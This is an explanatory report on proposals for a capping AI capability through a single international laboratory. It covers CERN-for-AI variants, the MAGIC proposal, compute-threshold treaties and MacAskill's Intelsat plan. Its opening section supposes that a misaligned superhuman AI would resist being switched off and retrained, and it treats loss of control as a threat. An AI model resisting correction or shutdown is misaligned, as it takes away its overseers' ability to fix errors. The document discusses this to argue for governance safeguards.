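# A single international AI project as a way to enforce a capability ceiling

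## What a capability ceiling is, and what "CERN for AI" can mean

A capability ceiling is an agreed upper limit on how capable any AI system may be. People who propose one usually set it at about human level. Developers could then build AI that does people's work about as well as people do, but nobody could build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. One way to enforce the limit would be to move all frontier development (training or improving AI systems at or beyond the most capable level anyone has reached) into a single laboratory under several governments, and to forbid it everywhere else. Such a laboratory is often called a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but many plans with that name don't include a capability ceiling.

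### Why stop at human level

The case for a ceiling starts from alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers train a system on examples and feedback rather than writing its goals in directly, and then look at how it behaves, so mistakes are normal and some only show up in use. Mistakes in an ordinary system are tolerable because the developers can switch it off, work out what went wrong and train it again. A system far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking might be able to stop them, and if its goals were wrong it would have a reason to, since retraining would replace those goals. Above some level of capability, then, the first serious alignment error may be permanent. A ceiling is meant to keep everyone below that level, where people can still recover from errors, while alignment research continues.

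Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect AI to outperform human experts in every cognitive domain soon, and they think the default path is highly likely to end in catastrophe, including human extinction. They list four dangers: loss of control, misuse by malicious actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in. The argument from correction deals mainly with loss of control. A ceiling at human-level AI would not prevent a government from using that AI against its own citizens.

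"Human level" is also less reassuring than it sounds, because software can be copied. A laboratory with enough chips could run a hundred thousand copies of one competent researcher day and night, and it is not obvious that people could still correct such an organisation. AI research is among the first things these copies would do. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) expect, in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, that AI near human level will bring rapid improvement in the other technologies AI depends on. So a ceiling at human level probably needs either a safety margin beneath it or a rule about what the permitted systems may work on.

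### Ceiling and compute cap

Nobody has a good way to measure capability. Tests work only on a system that already exists, so inspectors would discover a breach only after it had happened. Proposals therefore tend to use a compute cap, a limit on the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A developer can work out the total before training begins from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run, and inspectors can count the chips.

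For years, training compute was a decent stand-in for a model's capability. In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues calculated that the largest training run of 2023 used about 10 billion times as many operations as the largest of 2010, and they called this growth the most important driver of progress. They put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) at around 10^25 FLOP, and thought the biggest computing clusters then planned could train models with 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP around the end of the decade.

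The other driver is better algorithms, which get more capability out of each operation. Researchers combine the two as "effective compute":

E = C × A

where C is the physical compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms relative to some starting year. Juijn and colleagues reprint a chart, built on data from the research group Epoch AI, in which C grows about 17 million-fold from 2014 to the early 2020s and A about 22,000-fold. Suppose a treaty had frozen C in 2014 and algorithms had improved at the same pace anyway. Effective compute would still have risen by a factor of 22,000, which is a doubling every seven months or so. To hold E at a fixed level E*, the treaty's managers would have had to keep lowering the cap:

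C_cap(t) = E* / A(t)

In other words, they would have had to halve the cap every seven months. A cap that began at 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 10^24 after two years, and with each cut, a smaller and cheaper cluster could carry out a forbidden training run.

This overstates the problem somewhat, because the growth of A depends partly on C. Developers use spare computing power to test algorithms and generate training data. Juijn and colleagues also point out that OpenAI had to build large models before it could build efficient ones. Their example is GPT-4o mini, which came out less than a year and a half after the original GPT-4 and roughly matched it at between a hundredth and two-hundredth of the price, though price is an imperfect measure of efficiency. A hard cap would therefore slow algorithmic progress too. Nobody knows by how much, but a cap that applied only to single training runs,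 and not to the total stock of chips, would presumably slow it less.

A cap on training compute can also miss capability gained outside the main training run. In early 2025, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* described a shift away from imitating human data and towards two other methods. One is post-training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks after its main training and is rewarded for success. The other is extra computation at the moment of use, such as letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Treaty drafters can easily count post-training towards the cap. Computation at the moment of use is harder to cover because it isn't training, and the same model gives stronger answers when its owner uses more computation on each question. The paper also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which came close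 to the frontier on smaller budgets, as encouragement for latecomers. Both examples also count against relying on a compute cap to hold capability down.

A ceiling at human level would bind existing developers from the day it took effect, judging by recent progress in mathematics. In 2024 Juijn and colleagues reported that AI systems had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. *The human voice* (Sloan, 2026) notes that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, made with the help of AI. Whether the ceiling would also bind existing models depends on how the rule is worded. Today's models arguably already break a rule against any system that beats the best humans in even one field, because of their results in mathematics.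 If the rule covered only systems that beat the best people at nearly everything, today's models might stay legal while their successors did not. A ban on training would not remove models that already exist, since anyone with a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model.

### What CERN is

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. Physicists were leaving war-damaged Europe for the United States, and no European country could match American or Soviet physics alone, so the twelve pooled their money. In 2024 Chatham House, the London policy institute, counted 23 member states, 22 in Europe plus Israel. Each sends two delegates to the governing council, one representing its government and one its scientists. Each state has one vote, and the council decides by simple majority. Governments fund the laboratory, which publishes its results. Its remit is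 research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", as quoted in Wright's 2023 comparison of CERN with the AI projects proposed in its name.

In *The European Commission is playing with words* (February 2026), Hoos and Irgens, who chair a confederation of European AI laboratories, attribute CERN's success to six features and want all of them for AI. A treaty gives CERN legitimacy. It takes only public money and answers to no single company or government. Its council includes both political and scientific delegates, its funding runs for decades, and its people and machines are in one place. Scientists work there for a while, then take what they have learned home.

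Exclusivity, the rule that only the project may do frontier work, is not on the list. CERN never had the power to stop others from building accelerators, and others did build them. The United States ran the world's most powerful collider, the Tevatron near Chicago, until CERN's Large Hadron Collider overtook it in 2009. So much particle physics was concentrated at CERN because no member could afford such a machine by itself. The leading AI companies face little of that financial pressure. Abecassis and colleagues expected American firms to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Since cost will not concentrate frontier AI in one public laboratory, somebody would have to forbid frontier work elsewhere.

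CERN's openness is also a bad fit, because a laboratory with the only systems at the capability ceiling would have to guard their weights about as closely as a state guards weapons designs.

The Atomic Development Authority is a closer precedent than CERN for an exclusive international project. The United States proposed it in 1946 as an international body that would own or control the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry worldwide, but it was never created. The Legal Priorities Project's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, lists it with CERN and the fusion project ITER among the models for joint research.

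### Four kinds of plan under one name

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has since catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label. It can mean a public counterweight to the commercial laboratories, an institute that tests models, a programme to keep Europe competitive in computing power, or a joint project to build frontier systems. A plan's relevance to a capability ceiling depends on whether it creates another frontier developer and whether it stops the existing ones. On that basis, the proposals fall into four kinds: shared computing for science, a safety institute, a public competitor to the companies, and an exclusive frontier laboratory.

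The most modest version is shared computing. The Swiss-launched network ICAIN pools computing power, data and talent among partners in many countries, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* repeats its description as a "CERN for AI". In March 2024 the European Commission's science advisers proposed a "CERN for AI in Science", one of several plans that PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large-scale initiative on artificial intelligence* lists. These schemes give researchers machines and have little bearing on a ceiling as long as the machines stay well below frontier scale, which they may not. The Commission has also likened its planned "gigafactories" to CERN. The European policy group interface describes five sites, each with the equivalent of at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for training and running frontier models, and a €20 billion fund to cover about a third of the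 capital cost. Hoos and Irgens object that a string of supercomputers bears little resemblance to CERN. Each gigafactory would also be another place where somebody could train a model that exceeds the ceiling.

A safety institute would study and test AI systems but not build them. Marcus has argued for something close to this. According to Chatham House, such an institute could supply tests and auditing tools that companies have little commercial reason to make, and offer a career to researchers who do not want to work for those companies. Its weakness is that it would have to ask companies for access to the most capable systems, and would learn late about anything they kept private. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates an "AI Safety Project" from a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would develop or obtain advanced systems and spread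 their benefits. The paper also warns about access, and adds that moving safety researchers out of frontier companies may not be worth the loss. A safety institute could help determine where the ceiling lies and whether a given model is near it, but it could not make a company stop there.

Plans for a public competitor have the most money and political interest behind them, at least in Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called in July 2024 for a European AI research council modelled on CERN, and that September the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published the plan by Juijn and colleagues. It would cost €30 to 35 billion over three years, about a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Much of the money would go on chips. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips, mostly of an older generation, across the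 EU's eight public supercomputers. Microsoft alone was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. One site would house the researchers, and up to five others would house the computers.

The Centre's blueprint of early 2025 set out the institution's design. Member governments would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives, alongside one expert board overseeing the mission and another overseeing scaling and deployment. The first members would be EU and EEA countries and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The stated mission is trustworthy AI, and the safeguards look serious. But the blueprint also requires that the institution be able "to one day responsibly push the envelope of AI capabilities" on the world's most advanced systems. A capability ceiling would forbid anyone from doing that. *EU needs a CERN moment*, by Pataki and Reddel,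 calls the project the EU's best chance of "a seat at the table of global AI development". Taking that seat would add another developer at the frontier.

The Oxford Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, from November 2025, goes further in the same direction. It addresses "bridge powers", countries with real talent and resources but too little scale to sustain frontier development alone. The Blueprint estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. It argues that everyone else must either depend on American or Chinese systems or go without and grow weaker, but that bridge powers could "reach and then track or even surpass the AI frontier" by pooling chips, data and people. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. It roughly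 projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of the leading cluster from $3 billion to over $20 billion.

The memo proposes no limit on the partnership's own models and no ban on anyone else's. It does predict that frontier models would strengthen the members' position in negotiations over international AI policy, and the members could conceivably use that position to demand a ceiling. But this route is indirect, and by then there would be another developer to inspect, another set of weights to steal, and a new group of governments with billions invested in further progress. The memo also lists as an advantage that it is hard for a project with many member states to withhold technology, because the members' interests differ. That would probably make a ceiling hard to maintain too, since it requires members to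 withhold technology.

The last meaning of "CERN for AI" is an exclusive frontier laboratory. In a version published by the Future of Life Institute (2024), all frontier training runs would take place in one facility, which would share the resulting models with the outside world. A separate monitoring agency would supervise the facility. Restrictions on chip imports would provide enforcement, since only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could accumulate large amounts of computing power. Because the agency and the chip restrictions are what would stop everyone else from training frontier models, some advocates of binding limits would set up the agency first and build the laboratory later or never.

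Other descriptions are vaguer about the ban. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, in which many countries and companies pool their resources, though he is not certain that it is the right plan. Pooling resources would not by itself stop a company that stayed out from continuing its own work. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if all the other big companies joined. He also said he had always hoped for scientific collaboration as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work people can do, came close. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints the exchange under the heading "A CERN for AI". A ban would have to ensure that all the big companies joined the pause.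 The proposal for a Multilateral AGI Consortium (MAGIC) does spell out the ban. The Legal Priorities Project lists it under joint research, alongside the Human Genome Project and the James Webb Telescope.

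## One laboratory, and a ban everywhere else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, published by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis in October 2023, proposes a single institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. States would found MAGIC by treaty, support it jointly and outlaw equivalent work everywhere else, including on their own territory.

### Why the training has to happen in one place

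Hausenloy and colleagues want regulators to watch the training of advanced AI as it happens and abort it at the first sign of a dangerous capability. Some other schemes have auditors examine a model after training, which they think is too late, because a system may improve quickly during training and become dangerous before anyone tests it. Governments can regulate biological weapons before anyone builds them, and they want to treat advanced AI the same way. They argue that such close oversight requires all such training to take place in one facility, with a ban on it everywhere else.

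There are good reasons to distrust tests on finished models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that rewording a test can significantly change a model's score, and that nobody can list every dangerous capability in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests for the British government, does not think they can certify a system as safe.

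But this also counts against watching the training. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves point out that some capabilities of current models became evident only after companies had released the models to millions of users. An inspector watching the training would presumably have missed those capabilities too, and so had no reason to stop it. It also isn't obvious that constant oversight needs a single site, since inspectors could work full-time at three laboratories, or at eight.

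A better reason for exclusivity comes from the paper's discussion of safer ways to build AI. The paper calls for systems whose limits people can know beforehand. One candidate is "cognitive emulation", which imitates human-like reasoning so that the system's abilities stay predictable. Another is the "open agency" model, which separates a system's picture of the world from the parts that plan and act. The paper concedes that no design of this kind can compete with an opaque system trained on more compute. This loss of performance is called a "safety tax", and in a race it means the opaque system wins. A developer can accept the loss only if no rival is allowed to skip the safer design. Several laboratories under one limit would still compete with each other below it, so each would feel some pressure to drop the safer design. A single laboratory would face no such pressure from rivals. This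 argument doesn't depend on how good the inspectors are, but it does require a safer design that works, and the paper admits to having little empirical evidence for one.

### Two thresholds

MAGIC's members would sort training runs by the total number of operations they use. Above a lower "Frontier Threshold", national authorities would monitor the run, demand reports and carry out audits. Above a higher "Horizon Threshold", which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest setting at 10^24 FLOP, the authorities would forbid the run by default, and only MAGIC could carry out training at that scale. Development of narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue as before.

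To see how much that is, take Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. It can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, and a developer who trains a large model gets perhaps 40% of that in useful work, or 4 × 10^14. Then:

10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 chip-seconds ≈ 29,000 chip-days

That is 1,000 chips for 29 days. If a chip rents for $2 to $3 an hour, the run costs $1.4 million to $2.1 million, which a start-up can afford.

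The threshold of 10^24 FLOP was already below the frontier when it was proposed. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier, took around 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit. Computing sites have since grown much larger. One of the European Commission's planned gigafactories, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, would reach the limit in about seven hours. In 100 days of training a single model, it would reach 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 350 times the limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses a gigawatt-scale data centre as its example of a frontier site. Assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a gigawatt would power about 700,000 H100s, which would reach the limit in an hour. Few training runs use a whole site for months, but the largest of 2026 probably exceed the limit at least several hundred times over.

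Existing law also starts at much higher compute thresholds and doesn't ban training above them. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

Hausenloy and colleagues know that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, and would lower the threshold as algorithms improve. In the worst case, they would have to halve it every seven months. A limit of 10^24 FLOP in October 2023 would then fall to about 2 × 10^22 by December 2026, and three ordinary servers with eight H100s each could exceed it in a month.

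*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a later draft treaty, also bans training above 10^24 FLOP, but it restricts research into better algorithms as well. MAGIC's members would not restrict algorithm research outside the laboratory, so they would have to keep lowering their compute cap as algorithms improved.

### Cloud providers and chips

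Enforcement would begin with cloud providers, which rent out computing power. Almost all AI companies work with one, so member states would order the providers to refuse any training run above the threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would require no new domestic monitoring, since providers already track the size of their customers' jobs. States would then check one another's enforcement, perhaps by inspecting data centres as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants.

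The order to cloud providers is an easy first step, but it has an obvious gap because some developers supply their own computing power. Google rents out computing power and also trains frontier models, so it would have to refuse its own jobs. A developer that owns its data centre has no provider to refuse it. The paper also mentions that regulators could make data centres disclose large runs to an international auditor. For the biggest developers, that rule would probably matter more than the order to cloud providers.

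For the longer term, the MAGIC proposal would control access to advanced chips. In 2023 most commercial buyers anywhere could get an H100, and nobody kept track of where it went. Lennart Heim, a computing policy researcher quoted in the paper, estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. The paper predicted that this number would rise as chips became cheaper and more powerful. MAGIC's members would therefore keep a directory of advanced chips and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to any state that stayed out or broke the rules. Chips bought before the directory existed would still be a problem, and inspectors would need other ways to find hidden training runs on them.

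### The rule inside the laboratory

MAGIC itself would have no numerical ceiling. Its researchers would start from the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and work on safer designs. They would have to match existing capability with a system they could prove safe before they could slowly build more capable ones. If they could not show that a system was safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

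Proof of safety is therefore MAGIC's relaxation condition, the requirement for raising the ceiling. Taken literally, it is extremely strict, because nobody can prove that a large neural network is safe. The laboratory would have stayed at its first stage, with the world's ceiling at about the level of GPT-4. Finke says that a good relaxation condition should track the real level of risk and let outsiders tell when the laboratory has met it, but that these aims usually conflict. The proposal does not define the proof or name a judge, so although "provably safe" sounds as if it satisfies both aims, in practice it would mean whatever MAGIC's governing body accepted.

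A MAGIC founded today would also start from a higher level. Its first stage would be to match models that are far more capable than GPT-4 and may be close to human level, which is about where many advocates of a ceiling want development to stop.

Scholefield and colleagues describe two related proposals that do limit the laboratory. Tolga Bilge, who later worked with Miotti, proposed a Joint AI Safety Laboratory with sole permission to train models above 10^23 FLOP, and a ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP that would apply to everyone, including the laboratory. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues would move development to an international laboratory once it passed a "tolerable" level of risk, and forbid it at an "unacceptable" level until adequate safeguards existed. Bilge's ceiling would go out of date, but an inspector could check whether the laboratory had kept to it, whereas an inspector at MAGIC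 could examine only the laboratory's safety case. Critics object to exempting any project from the cap, arguing that an international laboratory knows no better than a company how to build such systems safely.

The human-level ceiling is meant to be temporary for MAGIC itself. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the laboratory to begin with narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. If its systems proved safe enough, it would move on to general-purpose AI that could automate a large share of the economy.

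MAGIC's safety research could itself be dangerous. Suppose its researchers found a way to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller model, which would still be opaque but easier to understand and control. Anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest models and get something far more capable. Under the proposal, MAGIC would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with member states. If such a method leaked, the members would also have to lower the compute cap for everyone else, because the same amount of compute would now produce a more capable model.

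### Secrecy, membership and the ten laboratories

The facility would be among the most secure on Earth. Its important systems would be air-gapped (disconnected from outside networks) and run on specialised encrypted hardware. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and risk prison if they disclosed secrets. Non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar AI projects after they left. The suggested location is somewhere neutral, such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

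The MAGIC proposal cites the Manhattan Project as an encouraging precedent. According to the proposal, the American military kept the project secret from 1942 to 1946, although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The example is awkward because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945. MAGIC would recruit from rival states as well as allies, and anyone who stole its model weights would have the finished product, not just a design.

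Hausenloy and colleagues accept that security conflicts with inclusion. They want any country to be able to join, because a ban works better the more states observe it, and because poorer countries otherwise have little say over AI and may suffer some of the worst damage from it. As a compromise, they would open the ban to all countries but limit participation in the laboratory's most advanced research. In exchange, all members would share the results, which cost almost nothing to copy, and later the profits. Most governments would therefore give up frontier AI at home for a share of the results and profits from a laboratory that few or none of their scientists could enter.

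The authors also concede that central control may slow safety research, since many groups trying different approaches would probably get further than one. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each free to choose its own scientific direction, though they expect this to make security and control harder. The network would also weaken their opening argument, because if constant oversight can work at nine sites, it doesn't require a single laboratory. Only the network's permission to train would remain exclusive, and the plan would begin to look like a system of licences for several developers.

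The MAGIC proposal does not address whether the plan is politically feasible or what laws the ban would need. It only sketches a sequence in which the United States and a few other countries that host most frontier development impose moratoria at home, these grow into a treaty, and the treaty creates MAGIC.

### From a kill switch to a draft treaty

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first released in October 2023, turned the idea into advice for the governments at the British summit. Its version of MAGIC has more power. Besides doing the research, MAGIC would set and revise the thresholds, certify national regulators and help to stop other people's projects in an emergency. It would thus set the cap for everyone else while being the only body exempt from it.

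Between the two thresholds, companies could still train models if they gave regulators affirmative evidence of safety. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, as it does in nuclear power. A developer might show, for example, that a system cannot deceive people by its own choice, or that breaking its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Miotti acknowledges that AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety, so if regulators took the rule seriously, they would have to ban training in most of this range too.

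The emergency system, or "kill switch", would let regulators detect a danger, raise an alarm and quickly halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would practise using it every few months. In one suggested drill, the government would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The drills are among the more useful ideas in the paper, because any capability ceiling would need somebody who could stop a run at short notice, however many laboratories there were.

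Miotti gives several reasons for keeping the moratorium threshold at 10^24 FLOP. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1998 that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s. GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the American bar exam. Leading researchers expected AGI within years, and most AI work needed far less compute than the threshold. These reasons support a limit close to or below what developers were then using, but they do not show why it should be 10^24 rather than 10^23 or 10^25. The timetable, which called for most of the major AI powers to sign a treaty within a year of the summit, was also ambitious and was not met.

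In November 2023, Miotti published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which contains a treaty text for states to sign. They would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21. A single H100 performs 10^21 FLOP in 29 days, so regulators would have to deal with a great many small developers. The treaty would take effect 60 days after two states ratified it.

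The articles include neither MAGIC nor its exemption. Something like MAGIC may come later, since Article VI commits the parties to negotiate over an international agency. That agency would verify compliance, study how to control very powerful AI, and adjust the thresholds. It could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. It is hard to see where that evidence would come from if nobody, including the agency, were allowed to train such systems. MAGIC's exemption solves that problem, but it lets one organisation run the risk of training them.

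The draft is also stricter than the MAGIC paper. It bars states from letting anyone possess or use a system above the threshold, not just train one, and it makes no exception for existing models, so governments would have had to withdraw GPT-4. Separately from the compute cap, it bans human-level AI, which it defines as AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of intellectual tasks. That puts the ceiling below human level, and a prosecutor could have argued that GPT-4 already violated the ban, citing its results on the bar exam and similar tests.

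Parts of the treaty's text would cause trouble. It counts only 32-bit operations, but developers do most training with 16-bit or smaller numbers, so a company could claim that hardly any of its work counted. The parties would review the thresholds about once a year. At the earlier pace of algorithmic progress, a fixed cap would let effective compute more than triple between reviews. A state could withdraw on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Finke recommends four months, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time. With six months' notice, a rival outside the treaty could finish one before a member was free to respond.

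### The ban first, the laboratory later

Hausenloy and his co-authors wanted the laboratory and the moratorium to start together. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) puts the ban first. Countries begin with national laws meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years (Phase 0), then create international institutions to stop rivalry between states from breaking the ban (Phase 1). Scientists lay the foundations for powerful AI under human control only after both steps (Phase 2).

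*A Narrow Path* includes a joint project, called GUARD, in Phase 1. One reader on the forum LessWrong took the plan's core to be a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with more concern for long-term stability and a ban on competitors. The reader suggested that GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions, which would make it more productive and more attractive to industry. Selling shares would also give the only permitted project investors who wanted it to move faster.

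Phase 0 forbids AIs from improving other AIs, a rule that MAGIC lacked and that a ceiling at human level probably needs. To keep the rule narrow, Phase 0 applies it only to "found systems", which developers obtain through mathematical optimisation. But as another reader pointed out, ChatGPT and nearly every other useful modern system come from optimisation, so the definition excludes ordinary software but very little modern AI.

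By 2026 Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, was asking for something simpler, a global ban on superintelligence. He made the case for it in February on a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. In June he explained how it would work in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). The United States would prohibit superintelligence at home and seek an international agreement based on "trust but verify". Each member would prevent development on its own territory, and members could use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders who tried to develop superintelligence. In September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), he urged governments to act at once and not wait for another warning shot.

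The June essay proposes no joint laboratory or exemption and gives no figure in FLOP. It also sets a higher ceiling. The 2023 treaty would have banned human-level AI, whereas the essay calls for a ban on systems that are vastly more capable than people and able to overpower a state's security institutions. Enforcement has changed less, as Miotti still relies on the chip supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that make them, and the American company Nvidia supplies most of the leading designs. Miotti warns that more efficient chips and algorithms could make monitoring impossible within a few years. He also describes how the US government used export controls earlier in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to disable both. This comes close to the 2023 kill switch,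 except that one government operated it alone.

Miotti may still favour a joint laboratory later, as *A Narrow Path* did, but he does not ask governments for one in the essay. There are practical reasons to leave it out. A ban fits into a parliamentary bill, and a campaigner who says that nobody can control superintelligence would have to explain why one laboratory should be allowed to work towards it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a LessWrong post, similarly says that the version of the proposal that includes a pause is nearly absent from the mainstream debate because its supporters would have to call openly for a pause. Even the request for a ban alone has met resistance. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of the British parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in September to support a bill for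 a ban, and that the government called it the wrong approach.

Without a laboratory, the plan also has no condition for relaxing the ban. MAGIC's researchers were supposed to produce the evidence that would justify raising the ceiling. The June essay says that no technical solution is in sight, and its plan assigns nobody to look for one, so the ban would last until governments changed their minds.

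## A project owned by a group of states

Other plans also call for a joint project, but one that would eventually build superintelligence. Governments would own the leading AI project together, so that it has enough of a lead to slow down when it has to. Whether this would create a capability ceiling depends on who can order the project to stop, and on how long it can stop without losing its lead.

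### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed of these plans is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. Nine states would found it: the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four states that are essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other states and very large companies could buy shares.

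The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so it would not need a new laboratory. It would own the models they made and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Eventually, it would build superintelligence.

So the plan would speed AI up, as MacAskill acknowledges, but in return he wants control over the pace later. He is worried about an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems do the research on their successors and progress becomes extremely fast. He thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time during this period could be hugely valuable. In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he argues that far more labour will go into safety once AI systems can do the research, so a month of delay after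 that point is worth more than a month now. He adds that those systems would not have to be perfectly aligned, because at around human level people could probably control them or pay them. MacAskill would therefore like to slow down at about the level where others want a ceiling, and then continue past it.

How long could the project linger if some outsiders kept going? Suppose they start level with it, except that its training runs are larger. Algorithms that double in efficiency every seven months improve 3.3-fold in a year. Growing budgets add a factor of about 2.4 a year, on the Oxford Blueprint's projection for the cost of the leading run. The outsiders' effective compute would then grow almost eightfold a year, and the time they need to catch up with a paused project is:

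t = ln(size advantage) ÷ ln(7.7)

A threefold advantage lasts about six months and a tenfold one about thirteen. MacAskill expects costs to grow much faster, with the leading run reaching $1 trillion by the end of the decade. At that rate the advantage would last five to ten months. These rough figures suggest that size alone provides about as much time as he asks for but much less than a long-term ceiling would need, so a longer pause depends on stopping the outsiders.

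MacAskill has become less sure of the plan since he first wrote it. He now thinks it is more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would make the power to pause less valuable.

### What the members would ban

In his summary, MacAskill proposes that members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty in his appendix is narrower. A member could still train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the project approved the run and could check that the model was not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. That threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. To reach it, a developer would need about 290,000 H100 chips for 100 days, which would cost $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion to rent, so very few organisations would ever need approval.

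States that did not join could be "in good standing" if they verifiably stayed below the threshold and did not attack members. States in good standing would get a share of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would exclude all other states from AI-related trade.

MacAskill explains the narrower ban in a companion note, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He worries most about AI that can do AI research, because that ability would quickly turn a manageable system into superintelligence. A ban on all large training runs would also stop AI that is good at forecasting, policy analysis or negotiating treaties, which governments could use to cope with other AI. He therefore proposes that the project's monopoly cover only runs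 above the threshold that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to develop other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could sell everything else. To enforce this, the project would test models regularly during training, or place its own supervisors inside the companies. Violators could lose the right to train models, or go to jail.

This is a limited ceiling, since it applies to one ability and only to outsiders. It would be hard to police because machine-learning research consists largely of programming, mathematics and running experiments, and a general model good at those already has most of the skills of an AI researcher. One reader asked where the bright line would be, an objection MacAskill had anticipated by noting that fraud is illegal even though no law can list every form of it. That works for fraud because a court can usually establish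 afterwards what somebody did and intended. But a company that trained a strong general model might not have intended to create an AI researcher. MacAskill also concedes that anyone who obtained the model might be able to add the missing ability with a little extra training.

The closest proposal to a ceiling in MacAskill's work is in another companion note, in which Forethought proposes that the United States promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month once a panel of experts judges that an intelligence explosion is about to begin. Countries that verifiably paused as well could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on issues ranging from limits on further AI development to the ownership of resources in space. A month is short enough for a country with a clear lead to risk it, and because the trigger is set beforehand, politicians would not have to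 argue over when to stop. The pause could be extended, but it ends by default, and any agreement to continue it would have to be reached during a month already full of other negotiations.

### The satellite precedent

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* argues that Intelsat is a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project because AGI, like satellites, will probably be used mainly for commerce and less for science or war. Intelsat's history also shows how the partners in a project dominated by the United States gained influence over what it built.

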